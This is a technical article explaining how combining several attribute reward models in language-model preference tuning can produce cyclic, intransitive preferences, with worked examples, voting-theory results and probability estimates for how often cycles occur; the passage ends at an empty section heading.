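# Intransitive preferences from combining attribute reward models

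## Attribute scores, pairwise comparisons and cycles

Developers who tune a language model often judge its responses to a prompt on several attributes, such as helpfulness, honesty and brevity, and then combine those judgements to decide which of two responses is better. The combined judgements can form a cycle, in which response A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. This is a problem because the standard methods for picking a response, and for training a model to write better ones, assume that responses can be ranked from best to worst.

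### Tuning a language model from comparisons

After initial training on web text, a model tends to continue text rather than answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a Llama model at this stage, given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. Its output included the right name, followed by a long run of unrelated web text. To turn such a model into a usable assistant, developers collect judgements about which responses people prefer and train it to produce more responses of that kind.

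Lambert divides the procedure into three steps. Developers first train the language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons between responses and use them to train a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. In the last step, the language model generates responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards responses with high scores. The language model in this step is usually called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Developers normally penalize the policy for drifting too far from the model they started with, since the reward model only approximates what people want.

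The best-known early version is InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI built it with a team of about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. The researchers then split each ranking into pairs, getting six pairs from four responses and 36 from nine. Because a ranking is an ordered list, the pairs from one contractor's ranking can never form a cycle. Pairs from different contractors can still conflict, and the contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

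To turn pairs into scores, developers need an assumption about how scores relate to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose response A scores 3 and response B scores 2. The difference is 1, so the probability that A beats B is 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 0.73. A third response C with a score of 1 would lose to B with the same probability, and to A, which is two points ahead, with probability 0.88. Adding ten to all three scores would not change these probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

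To train the reward model, developers use pairs for which they know the labeler's preference and adjust the model so that the formula makes those preferences more probable. The loss they minimise is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the observed choice. In the example, the loss is about 0.31 if the labeler preferred A and 1.31 if the labeler preferred B. In the second case, training pushes the two scores closer together or reverses their order.

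### Why developers score attributes separately

Scoring overall quality with one number requires deciding in advance how much each attribute counts. Ouyang and colleagues faced this problem when users asked for something potentially harmful. They told labelers to prioritize helpfulness when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, because those were what the team ultimately cared about. The same pair of responses could therefore get opposite labels in the two phases.

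*ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift in the field from overall scores to ratings on several narrower attributes, because overall scores are hard to assign when quality is complex and partly subjective. The paper itself concerns safety and uses ten rules, one of which is against stereotyping by race, gender or sexual orientation. Two public datasets contain ratings of this kind for general conversation. GPT-4 assigned the scores in *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), and paid human annotators assigned those in *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024).

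| | UltraFeedback | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 63,967 | 10,681 |
| Responses per prompt | 4 | 2 |
| Attributes | instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness | helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
| Scale | 1 to 5 | 0 to 4 |
| Scored by | GPT-4 | at least three people per response |
| Single reward | average of the attribute scores | 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence |

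In UltraFeedback, truthfulness concerns whether a response fits the facts and the instructions, while honesty concerns whether it expresses uncertainty when it should. A confident, correct answer could therefore score well on truthfulness and badly on honesty. In HelpSteer2, the complexity and verbosity scores describe a response without rating its quality. The Nvidia team left both out of its single reward, and when it trained a model to write to specified attribute levels, it got better responses by requesting the middle value of 2 on these attributes than by requesting 4. Anyone using brevity as an attribute therefore has to decide first whether shorter is better, and whether there is a point past which it becomes worse.

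Some attributes also overlap much more than others. In HelpSteer2, the correlation between helpfulness and correctness is 0.94, so the two scores give nearly the same information. Helpfulness correlates with coherence at 0.50, complexity at 0.18 and verbosity at 0.06.

Cui and colleagues compared a reward model trained on averaged attribute scores with one trained on a single overall score, both from GPT-4, and mixed the same outside data into each training set. On average over four test sets, the model trained on attribute scores predicted human choices correctly 71.0% of the time, and the other model 69.9%. Most of the gap came from one test set. GPT-4 also scored attributes with all four responses side by side but gave overall scores one response at a time, so the side-by-side view, rather than splitting up the judgement, may account for some of the gain.

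In a later Nvidia experiment, however, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) found that a reward model trained on helpfulness alone scored slightly higher on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, than one trained on all five attributes (93.0 versus 92.4). They add in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that using a single attribute avoids possible conflict between five objectives. Separate scores are therefore probably more useful for control than for accuracy. They let a developer see that a response is correct but far too long, and change the weights without collecting new data. Wang, Dong and colleagues also argue that a reward model with a separate output for verbosity is less likely to mistake length for quality, a common fault in models trained only on which response was preferred.

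In the end, both teams added their attribute scores together. A developer can instead take a vote across attributes on each pair of responses, but this can create cycles even though each attribute ranks the responses consistently.

### Attribute reward models and pairwise judges

An attribute reward model gives each response one number for one attribute. A single network can score several attributes. The HelpSteer2 reward model, for example, has five outputs and is trained to predict the human ratings directly instead of through the Bradley-Terry formula. Regardless of the training method, scores on one attribute cannot form a cycle, because each response gets a fixed number. If A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A must score higher than C. The scores therefore always rank the responses, possibly with ties.

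A pairwise judge instead takes a prompt and two responses and returns a verdict on which response is better. The judge may be a person, a network trained for the task, or a general language model with written instructions. Lambert reproduces a widely used set of such instructions, which direct the model to compare the two responses, give a brief explanation, and end with a verdict for either assistant or a tie. Because the judge makes each comparison separately and doesn't give either response a score that carries over to other comparisons, its verdict on A and C need not be consistent with its verdicts on A and B and on B and C.

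The order in which a judge sees the responses can be enough to cause a cycle. If a judge always picks the second response and is shown B then A, C then B, and A then C, it will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, whatever the texts contain. Real judges have a weaker form of this bias. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to the way language models process earlier and later passages differently, and reports that judges remain noticeably sensitive to order even when the order is shuffled during training. People may have a milder version of the bias. The annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* favoured the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, though this may be because stronger models wrote more of the second responses.

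Pairwise judges also require more evaluations for a large set of responses. An attribute reward model needs ten evaluations to score ten responses, but a judge needs 45 to compare every pair once.

Developers accept this because comparisons can reveal differences that ratings miss. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the same annotators rated each response and then chose between the two. When the two responses had equal helpfulness ratings, the annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. Some of these preferences may reflect qualities other than helpfulness, since annotators chose the better response overall, but a five-step scale is bound to give the same rating to some responses that a reader can tell apart. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues go further, arguing that human preferences may themselves be cyclic and that a model that gives each response a single number cannot represent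 cyclic preferences.

*Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives two root causes of cycles in a combined comparison. Merging several attributes into one preference can produce them, and so can inconsistent verdicts on a single attribute before any merging. The paper connects the first cause to psychologist Amos Tversky's 1969 study of the same effect in human choices.

The type of scorer narrows down the cause of a cycle. If every attribute has its own reward model, each attribute has a consistent order, so the cycle must come from the way the developer combined them. If pairwise judges supplied the verdicts, the cycle may come from the combination, from inconsistent verdicts within an attribute, or from both, so the verdicts on each attribute need checking separately. The two causes can overlap because one named attribute may contain several others. "Helpfulness", for example,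 includes accuracy, completeness and tone. A judge might prefer A to B because A is more accurate, B to C because B is more complete, and C to A because C is friendlier. These verdicts are inconsistent within one named attribute, but the inconsistency comes from the several attributes it contains.

### Preference graphs and Condorcet winners

A preference graph shows all this at once. Each response is a point, and an arrow runs from the winner of each pair to the loser, with no arrow for an exact tie. When the comparison yields a share of votes or an averaged probability (the aggregated preference), the winner is the response with more than one half, and its margin is the amount above one half.

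A cycle is a closed chain of arrows, such as A to B, B to C and C back to A. Cycles can be longer, but when there are no ties, every longer cycle contains a cycle of three. For example, if the arrows run from A to B, B to C, C to D and D back to A, there must also be an arrow between A and C. If it runs from C to A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If it runs from A to C, then A, C and D form a cycle.

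Preferences are intransitive when A beats B and B beats C but A does not beat C. Either C beats A, which makes a cycle, or A and C tie.

A Condorcet winner, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician, is a response that beats every other response in pairwise comparison. There can be at most one. If there are no ties and no Condorcet winner, the graph must contain a cycle: start at any response, move to one that beats it, then to one that beats that, and since every response loses to something and the set is finite, the path sooner or later returns to a response already visited. The converse does not hold. Consider four responses with these six results:

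- D beats A, D beats B, D beats C
- A beats B, B beats C, C beats A

D is the Condorcet winner, and the other three form a cycle below it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues note that a cycle may involve only the weaker responses, so they count prompts with a cycle separately from prompts without a Condorcet winner.

How much such a cycle matters depends on the task. A developer who needs one response to show a user can take D, but the cycle may be a problem for a developer who needs training data. For one of their training runs, Wang, Dong and colleagues generated ten responses to each prompt and paired the highest-scoring, as the one to imitate, with the lowest-scoring, as the one to avoid. Their scores were weighted sums, so only a tie could leave the lowest unclear. Given only the six results above, a developer would choose D to imitate but have no basis for choosing which response to avoid, because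 A, B and C each have one win and two losses.

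## Which ways of combining attributes can produce cycles

A rule for combining attributes cannot produce a cycle if it gives each response one number and prefers the response with the higher number. The number may depend on the prompt but not on the other response in the comparison. Tversky makes this point in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) and adds the converse, that any consistent order of a finite set of options can be represented by such numbers. A rule therefore avoids cycles whenever such numbers exist, even if it never calculates them.

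The philosopher Muñoz (2022), in *Sources of transitivity*, shows that options with fixed scores on several dimensions can still form a cycle, depending on how the comparison combines the scores. Giving each response a fixed score on each attribute therefore does not guarantee transitive preferences.

### An example with three responses

Suppose three attribute reward models, each trained with the Bradley-Terry formula, score three responses to the same prompt. One of the models scores brevity and gives shorter responses higher scores.

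| Response | Helpfulness | Honesty | Brevity | Score sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5 | 1 | 2 | 6.5 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Each response comes first on one attribute, second on another and last on a third. Whether the preferences among the responses form a cycle depends on the rule the developer uses to combine the attributes.

| Rule | Can it cycle? | Result for A, B and C |
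|---|---|---|
| Weighted score sum | No | A first, B and C tied (equal weights) |
| Sum of transformed scores | No | A first, B and C tied (reference score of 2) |
| Weights that depend only on the prompt | No | Depends on the weights |
| Weights that depend on the pair | Yes | A beats C, C beats B, B beats A (largest gap decides) |
| Majority vote | Yes | A beats B, B beats C, C beats A |
| Thresholds that ignore small differences | Yes | A beats C, C beats B, B beats A (threshold of 1.5) |
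| Averaged Bradley-Terry probabilities | Yes, except with two equally weighted attributes | A beats B, B beats C, C beats A |
| One judge comparing whole responses | Yes | Depends on the judge |

### Adding up scores

A weighted score sum multiplies each attribute score by a weight and adds the results. Each response gets one number, so the preferences cannot cycle, but the order depends heavily on the weights. Doubling the weight on honesty puts B first with a total of 9, ahead of C with 8 and A with 7.5. Doubling the weight on brevity instead puts C first with 9.

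Transforming the scores before adding them doesn't create cycles either. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) propose a transformation in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* because a plain sum lets a strong score on one attribute make up for a poor score on another. In their example, one response has a 0.9 chance of beating a reference response on each of two attributes, while another has a 0.99 chance on one and a 0.45 chance on the other. The two responses have the same total Bradley-Terry score, even though the second is probably worse than the reference on one attribute.

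Their alternative is to choose a reference score for each attribute and add up

log σ(score − reference score)

over the attributes, where σ is the logistic function in the Bradley-Terry formula, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the response beats the reference on that attribute. If the judgements on different attributes are independent for a given response, the sum is the logarithm of the probability that it beats the reference on all of them. That probability is 0.81 for the balanced response and about 0.45 for the other.

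The references in their experiments depended on the prompt and never on the response being compared against. For harmlessness, they used the score of a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they used the score that 85% of responses fall below, estimated from 64 sampled responses to each prompt.

With a reference score of 2 on every attribute, A has an 11.0% chance of beating the reference on all three, and B and C have 9.8% each. Raising the honesty reference to 3 changes the order to B (6.7%), C (5.3%) and A (4.9%). Changing the reference can therefore change the winner, but it cannot produce a cycle.

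A developer may also want the weights to vary, so that honesty counts for more on a medical question than on a request for a poem. Li and colleagues describe two systems that adjust the combination automatically. One combines the scores with a small neural network called a gating network, and the other uses a network to select the relevant safety rules for each input. If the weights depend only on the prompt, all responses to that prompt share them, so the rule is an ordinary score sum and cannot produce cycles. Weights that also depend on the response being scored cannot produce cycles either, because each response still gets one number.

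Cycles become possible when the weights depend on both responses in a comparison. Suppose a developer lets the attribute with the largest gap decide each comparison because it shows the clearest difference. Then B can beat A on honesty, C can beat B on brevity, and A can beat C on helpfulness, which forms a cycle.

Missing scores can have the same effect. Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988), in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, describe an experiment in which people gave more weight to dimensions on which both options had scores. They illustrate the consequence with three students, each with grades in two subjects:

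- X has an A in English and a B in maths
- Y has a B in English and an A in history
- Z has an A in maths and a B in history

Each pair shares one subject. A judge who relies mainly on the shared subject prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Responses could form a cycle in the same way if an attribute applied to only some of them. Citation accuracy, for example, applies only to responses that cite something.

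### Majority votes

A majority vote can produce a cycle. Each attribute counts as one vote for the response with the higher score. For example, with three attributes, response A could beat B on helpfulness and brevity, B could beat C on helpfulness and honesty, and C could beat A on honesty and brevity, each by two votes to one.

Condorcet's voting paradox has the same pattern. In Muñoz's version, Alan ranks apples first, then bananas, then cherries. Betty ranks bananas first, then cherries, then apples, and Chico ranks cherries first, then apples, then bananas. A majority therefore prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples. Replacing Alan, Betty and Chico with helpfulness, honesty and brevity gives the rankings in the example.

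May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, applied the idea to a single person weighing several criteria. He argued that choices based on numerous criteria can be circular, in which case no utility scale can represent them. Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe his experiment, in which 62 college students compared three hypothetical marriage partners:

| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
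|---|---|---|---|
| A | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| B | intelligent | very good looking | poor |
| C | fairly intelligent | good looking | rich |

The rankings on the three attributes again match those in the example. Seventeen students had cyclic preferences, all preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. May took this shared direction as evidence that they were choosing the partner who was better on most attributes. The other 45 ranked the partners consistently, 21 of them by intelligence. The choices were hypothetical, and most students apparently did not count attributes, so the experiment is better evidence that some people use a majority rule than that people usually do. Researchers also disagree about how often people's cycles reflect stable preferences.

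More recent work on language models has returned to voters. In an appendix to *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), Munos, Valko and colleagues give an example with three people who each score three responses:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Response 2 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Response 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

Each person has a consistent ranking, but a randomly chosen person prefers response 1 to response 2, response 2 to response 3, and response 3 to response 1, each with probability 2/3. A majority vote therefore produces a cycle. Each response's scores add up to 15, so summing them would produce a three-way tie instead. The arithmetic would be the same if the columns were attributes.

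Requiring a larger majority does not always prevent cycles. Bar-Hillel and Margalit consider a rule under which one option beats another only if it ranks higher on at least eleven of twelve attributes, and even this rule can produce a cycle once there are twelve options. Requiring all the attributes to agree does prevent cycles, but it leaves most pairs without a winner.

A developer can also use a majority vote in which each attribute's vote is random, going to the higher-scoring response with its Bradley-Terry probability. In the example, A then beats B with probability 0.640, B beats C with probability 0.581, and C beats A with probability 0.564. Makhijani and Ugander (2018) study this rule in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* and show that three attributes are enough to produce cycles of any length, with every win probability in the cycle arbitrarily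 close to 1.

### Thresholds that ignore small differences

Reward models make errors, so a developer may decide to ignore small differences in their scores. Tversky analyses a rule of this kind for choosing between job applicants. An employer cares most about intelligence but knows test scores are unreliable. If two applicants differ by more than three IQ points, the employer picks the more intelligent one, and otherwise the more experienced one.

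The rule seems sensible but can cycle with only two attributes. Tversky gives an abstract example, which becomes the following if one unit is the threshold and helpfulness comes before honesty:

| Response | Helpfulness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 6 |
| Y | 3 | 4 |
| Z | 4 | 2 |

X and Y differ by only one point on helpfulness, which does not exceed the threshold, so X wins on honesty. Y beats Z in the same way. But the two one-point differences add up to a two-point difference between Z and X, which exceeds the threshold, so Z wins on helpfulness.

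Responses A, B and C also form a cycle if the developer compares each pair on helpfulness, then honesty, then brevity, and lets the first difference of more than 1.5 points decide. A beats C on helpfulness, B beats A on honesty, and C beats B on brevity. The majority vote produced the reverse cycle from the same scores, so the direction of a cycle need not reflect anything about the responses themselves.

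A threshold can also make preferences intransitive without a cycle. If each attribute counts as one vote but differences of one point or less are ignored, A beats C and C beats B, while A and B tie at one vote each.

Rounding the scores before comparing them would avoid the cycle. If the developer rounds to the nearest multiple of 1.5, A has 3 on helpfulness while B and C both have 1.5. A therefore ranks first, and B ranks above C because it scores higher on honesty. Each response keeps the same rounded scores in every comparison, so checking the attributes in a fixed order always gives a consistent ranking. However, two nearly equal scores can fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary and count as different.

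### Averaged probabilities

A majority vote doesn't count the size of each lead. A developer can keep more information by converting each lead into a Bradley-Terry probability and averaging the probabilities across attributes. Response A leads B by 1.5 on helpfulness, trails by 2 on honesty and leads by 1 on brevity. The probabilities are 0.818, 0.119 and 0.731, and their average is 0.556, so A beats B.

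The other two comparisons complete the same cycle as the vote, with B beating C at 0.527 and C beating A at 0.513. Whether the cycle appears, however, depends on the scale of the scores:

| Comparison | Scores halved | Original scores | Scores doubled | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.524 | 0.556 | 0.617 | 0.667 |
| B against C | 0.505 | 0.527 | 0.593 | 0.667 |
| C against A | 0.489 | 0.513 | 0.589 | 0.667 |

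The cycle disappears once the scores shrink to about 80% of their original size. When they are halved, A beats both B and C.

This happens because the logistic curve is nearly straight for small differences and flattens out for large ones. A leads C by 2.5 on helpfulness and trails by 1 on each of the other two attributes, so A has the higher score sum. But A's lead raises its probability on helpfulness only 0.424 above one half, while C's two leads each raise its probability by 0.231, or 0.462 in total, so C wins under averaging. If the scores are halved, A's lead adds 0.277 and C's two leads add 0.245 in total, so A wins. At small enough scales, averaging gives the same winner as the score sum unless the sums are tied. The averages approach the shares in a majority vote as the scale grows.

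For a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry formula, the scale of the scores has some meaning, because a larger difference in scores represents a more lopsided preference among labelers. Score differences don't have this meaning in a model trained to predict ratings from 0 to 4, such as the HelpSteer2 reward model. Applying the formula to its scores sets the scale arbitrarily, and in a close case that choice alone can decide whether there is a cycle.

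With two equally weighted attributes, the average cannot cycle at any scale. Write d₁ and d₂ for A's leads over B on the two attributes, with a negative number for a deficit. A beats B if

½σ(d₁) + ½σ(d₂) > ½

which means that σ(d₁) > 1 − σ(d₂). Since 1 − σ(d₂) equals σ(−d₂), this is the same as σ(d₁) > σ(−d₂). The logistic function always increases, so the condition holds exactly when d₁ > −d₂, or d₁ + d₂ > 0. In other words, A beats B exactly when A has the higher score sum. The average does not calculate one number per response, but it always agrees with a rule that does.

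This argument depends on the two curves cancelling exactly, and unequal weights prevent that. Take responses X, Y and Z from the threshold example and give helpfulness a weight of 0.6 and honesty 0.4. The results are:

- X beats Y: 0.6 × σ(−1) + 0.4 × σ(2) = 0.514
- Y beats Z: also 0.514, because the differences are the same
- Z beats X: 0.6 × σ(2) + 0.4 × σ(−4) = 0.536

X's two-point lead on honesty outweighs its one-point deficit on helpfulness. Against Z, both gaps double, but a two-point lead on honesty already contributes almost as much as any lead can, so X loses because helpfulness has the heavier weight. With equal weights, X would beat both of the others.

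A third attribute has a similar effect even when the weights are equal, as in the example of A, B and C. Tversky proved a general theorem that covers both cases. It applies to rules that take the difference on each attribute, transform it with an increasing function that treats leads and deficits symmetrically, and add up the results. With three or more attributes, such a rule is transitive for all possible scores only if every function is linear, which makes the rule a weighted sum of scores. With two attributes, the two functions must be the same apart from a change of scale. Averaged Bradley-Terry probabilities use a curved function, so with three or more attributes some set of scores must break transitivity. The theorem does not establish how common such scores are.

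A developer can avoid this risk by multiplying the probabilities instead. On each attribute, A's probability of beating B divided by B's probability of beating A equals e raised to A's lead. Multiplying these ratios across attributes adds the leads, so the response with the larger product always has the higher score sum. For A against B, the products are 0.071 and 0.043, a ratio of e^0.5, which matches A's half-point lead in score sum.

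### One judge weighing everything at once

Many developers skip the separate scores and have one pairwise judge weigh all the attributes at once, which does not guarantee a consistent order.

How a judge sees the responses may affect how the judge compares them. According to Tversky, a person can either form an overall value for each option and then compare the two values, or compare the options one attribute at a time and add up the advantages. He suggests that people are more likely to form overall values when they see the options one after another, and to compare by attribute when they see the information attribute by attribute. His example is political campaigns, where candidates can either present their full programmes separately or debate issue by issue.

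Tversky's suggestion was about people, so applying it to language models is only an analogy. If they behave similarly, asking a judge to assess both responses on helpfulness, then honesty, then brevity could encourage the kind of comparison that allows cycles.

Asking the judge to score each response separately rules out cycles, as long as the developer keeps one score per response. Scoring several responses side by side also rules out cycles among those responses. In UltraFeedback, for example, a response's score may have depended on the other three responses, but it did not change from one comparison to the next. Muñoz gives the example of ranking baseball teams by wins. A team's total depends on which other teams are in the league, but the totals still put the teams in order.

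### What Arrow's theorem adds

Majority voting is not the only way to combine rankings, and a developer might hope that another method would keep its advantages without the cycles. The economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951 limits how far this can go. Applied to attributes, it concerns cases with at least three responses in which the developer uses only each attribute's ranking. No rule can then do all of the following:

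- produce a consistent overall ranking, whatever rankings the attributes give
- put A above B whenever every attribute does
- decide between A and B using only how the attributes rank those two responses
- prevent any single attribute from dictating the overall ranking

Majority voting satisfies every condition except the first. Awarding points by rank violates the third instead. With two points for first place, one for second and none for third, A, B and C each get three points. Suppose a fourth response, D, is slightly worse than A on every attribute, with scores of 3.4, 0.9 and 1.9. With D included, and three points for first place, two for second, one for third and none for fourth, A gets six points, C five, B four and D three. Adding D makes A the winner, although nothing about A, B or C has changed. This is awkward for a developer who samples responses from a model, because the number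 of near-copies depends partly on chance.

Some economists think that Arrow asked for too much. *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) calls his third condition, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, an unfortunate idea, and argues that economists have neglected information about utility beyond what people's choices reveal. Attribute reward models supply this kind of information because they measure how much better one response is than another. Adding up the scores uses the sizes of these differences, so it can compare A and B without reference to C and still give a consistent order. But the scores need a common scale, so that a developer can say how many points of honesty are worth one point of helpfulness, and Arrow's theorem does not provide that scale.

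### Votes and sums compared

The main advantage of a vote is that it needs no common scale. A developer can stretch or compress the scores on any attribute without changing the votes, as long as the order stays the same. According to Bar-Hillel and Margalit, a majority rule is most tempting when the attributes seem equally important, trade-offs between them are hard to make, and only rankings are available.

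Voting also limits the effect of one inflated score. If the honesty reward model overrates B by two points, B's score sum rises from 6 to 8 and B overtakes A for first place. The votes do not change, because B already ranked first on honesty. An error large enough to reverse an attribute's ranking would change that attribute's vote, but each attribute still has only one vote in any comparison.

The disadvantage is that real differences count no more than errors. C beats A by two votes to one, and still would if A's helpfulness score were 35 instead of 3.5. Muñoz considers this a decisive objection to majority rule as a general account of value, because an option that is slightly better in two ways and vastly worse in a third should not have to win. He asks whether some rule differs enough from addition to permit cycles but is less implausible than majority rule. Averaging probabilities is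 one candidate, because it gives larger differences more weight, but only up to a limit.

The result of a vote also depends on how the developer divides quality into attributes. Helpfulness and correctness nearly coincide in HelpSteer2, so in a vote between helpfulness, correctness and brevity, the first two would usually agree and outvote brevity. A sum of scores can also count the same quality twice, but a developer who notices can reduce the weights on the overlapping scores without discarding either one.

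For most purposes, a consistent order probably matters more than avoiding a common scale. But the weights are hard to justify, which Li and colleagues call a significant open problem. Equal weights ignore differences in importance and reliability, and choosing the weights that score best on a benchmark risks overfitting the reward model to that benchmark.

Li and colleagues propose giving less weight to safety rules whose ratings have higher entropy, a measure of spread that is highest when every rating is equally common. They do this because, across ten rules on one safety dataset, entropy had a correlation of −0.96 with how often a rule picked the response that humans preferred. The weights are the same for every response, so the method cannot produce cycles. It discounts unreliable ratings, but a developer still has to decide how much honesty to give up for a more helpful response.

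## How often cycles should be expected

With three attributes and three responses, a majority vote produces a cycle in 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or 5.6%. The rate in practice can be much lower or higher, depending on how far the responses differ in overall quality, how much the attributes overlap, and how the developer chose the responses.

### Counting the combinations

Without ties, one attribute can rank three responses in six ways, so three attributes can rank them in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways. In the cycle where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each win requires at least two votes, so the cycle requires at least six. A single ranking can't be cyclic, so each attribute can agree with at most two of the three wins. Each of the three attributes must therefore agree with exactly two.

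Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Only the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, with the best response first, agree with two of these three wins. Each must appear once, because otherwise one of the wins gets fewer than two votes. There are six ways to assign these rankings to the three attributes, and the reverse cycle adds six more, so 12 assignments produce a cycle.

The chance of a cycle is 5.6% if all 216 combinations are equally likely. Voting theorists call this assumption impartial culture. It means that each attribute ranks the responses at random, independently of the others.

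Adding attributes raises the chance slightly, up to a limit of 8.8%. If the three pairwise results were independent coin flips, the chance would be 25%, since two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. But a random ranking puts A above B and B above C only one time in six, compared with one in four for independent flips. The votes on neighbouring links of the cycle therefore have a correlation of −1/3. With very many attributes, the vote margins follow a normal distribution with the same correlations, and the chance that all three are positive is

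1/8 − (3/4π) × arcsin(1/3) = 0.0439

Doubling this to include the reverse cycle gives 8.8%.

The number of responses matters more. William Gehrlein and Peter Fishburn published exact values for many cases in 1976. Under impartial culture, the chance that there is no Condorcet winner is:

| Responses | 3 attributes | 5 attributes | Very many attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% | 6.9% | 8.8% |
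| 4 | 11.1% | 13.9% | 17.5% |
| 5 | 16.0% | 20.0% | 25.1% |
| 7 | 23.9% | 29.6% | 36.9% |
| 10 | 32.4% | 39.7% | 48.9% |

With four or more responses, the chance of at least one cycle is higher than these figures, because there can be a cycle among the responses that a Condorcet winner beats. Ten responses contain 120 groups of three, and with three attributes an average of 120/18, or about 6.7, of those groups are cyclic.

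An even number of attributes can split evenly, so with four attributes a response needs three votes to beat another. A cycle of three responses would need nine votes, but the attributes can supply only eight, two each, so such a cycle is impossible. Four responses can form a cycle, but only if each attribute has a different one of four rotated rankings, such as ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. If the rankings were random and had no ties, the chance of this would be 1 in 2,304. A dataset like UltraFeedback, with four attributes and four responses per prompt, would then almost never produce a cycle under a strict majority rule. The attributes would often split two-two instead, and these splits can also leave the responses without a consistent order.

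### Why cycles become almost certain with many responses

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that the chance of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. Their theorem concerns human labelers, but the mathematics is the same for attributes. It assumes that:

- there are at least three labelers
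- each labeler ranks all the responses without ties
- the labelers' rankings are independent draws from the same distribution

In the simplest version, that distribution is impartial culture. The proof for three labelers divides n responses into separate groups of three, leaving out any remainder. Because the groups have no responses in common, the order within one group is independent of the order within another. Each group avoids a cycle with probability 17/18, so the chance that they all do is

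(17/18)^⌊n/3⌋

where ⌊n/3⌋ is the number of groups. The chance of a cycle is at least one minus this figure, which comes to 16% for 10 responses, 52% for 39 and 95% for 159. These are low estimates. With ten responses, the proof uses three of the 120 possible groups, and the table above already gives a 32% chance of having no Condorcet winner.

Liu and colleagues also show that the chance of a Condorcet winner falls to zero, though more slowly, as the number of responses n grows. With three labelers, it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. A developer who samples a handful of responses is far from either limit.

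### Responses that differ in quality

Impartial culture treats every response as equally good, but real responses to a prompt usually differ in quality. For example, a response that misunderstands the question will probably do worse on most attributes than one that answers it well.

The more general version of the theorem allows for this by giving each response a positive weight. Each labeler fills first place by drawing a response with probability proportional to its weight, then fills second place from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. Response A ranks above response B with probability

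λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B)

where λ_A and λ_B are their weights. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with each weight equal to e raised to the response's score. The theorem still holds as long as all the weights lie between two fixed positive numbers.

For three attributes and three responses, the chance of a cycle in this model is

12(λ_A λ_B λ_C)² / [(λ_A + λ_B + λ_C)³ (λ_A + λ_B)(λ_B + λ_C)(λ_C + λ_A)]

It falls quickly as the responses become less equal:

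| Weights of the three responses | Chance that each response ranks above the next on one attribute | Chance of a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1/2 | 5.6% |
| 4, 2, 1 | 2/3 | 2.5% |
| 9, 3, 1 | 3/4 | 0.8% |
| 16, 4, 1 | 4/5 | 0.3% |

The theorem shows that cycles eventually appear, but in this case its constants are far too cautious for estimating how many responses that takes. For m labelers, where m is three or at least five, the proof relies on each group of three responses having at least a (L²/6H²)^m chance of a cycle, where L is the lowest weight and H the highest. If there are three labelers and the best response has twice the weight of the worst, this is 1 in 13,824, and the proof guarantees an even chance of a cycle only with about 29,000 responses. The exact formula gives each group at least a 1 in 24 chance, so 51 responses are enough for that.

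The paper's simulations do not establish how often to expect cycles among real responses either. In the simulations, one response had an advantage over the rest, which were all equal. At its largest, this advantage made the favoured response rank above any other 62% of the time. The simulations also used between 100 and 400 responses, far more than a developer would normally compare.

If quality varies widely, the cycles that remain should mostly involve responses of similar quality, and may lie below a clear winner.

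Data from outside language models fit this account. Makhijani and Ugander counted cyclic groups of three in nine sets of pairwise comparisons and found few in most of them. In ratings of 100 jokes, 90 of the 161,700 groups were cyclic, and three of the seven elections had none. Makhijani and Ugander suggest that a competitor's skills tend to be correlated, because someone who is much weaker in defence than in attack has a strong reason to work on defence.

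The main exception was the video game *Super Street Fighter IV*, where 476 of 6,545 groups of three characters (7.3%) were cyclic, close to the 8.8% limit for random rankings. Some of these cycles probably arose by chance, since there were only about 42 games per pair of characters. The three-attribute voting model that Makhijani and Ugander fitted to the results predicted 167 cyclic groups.

### Attributes that overlap or conflict

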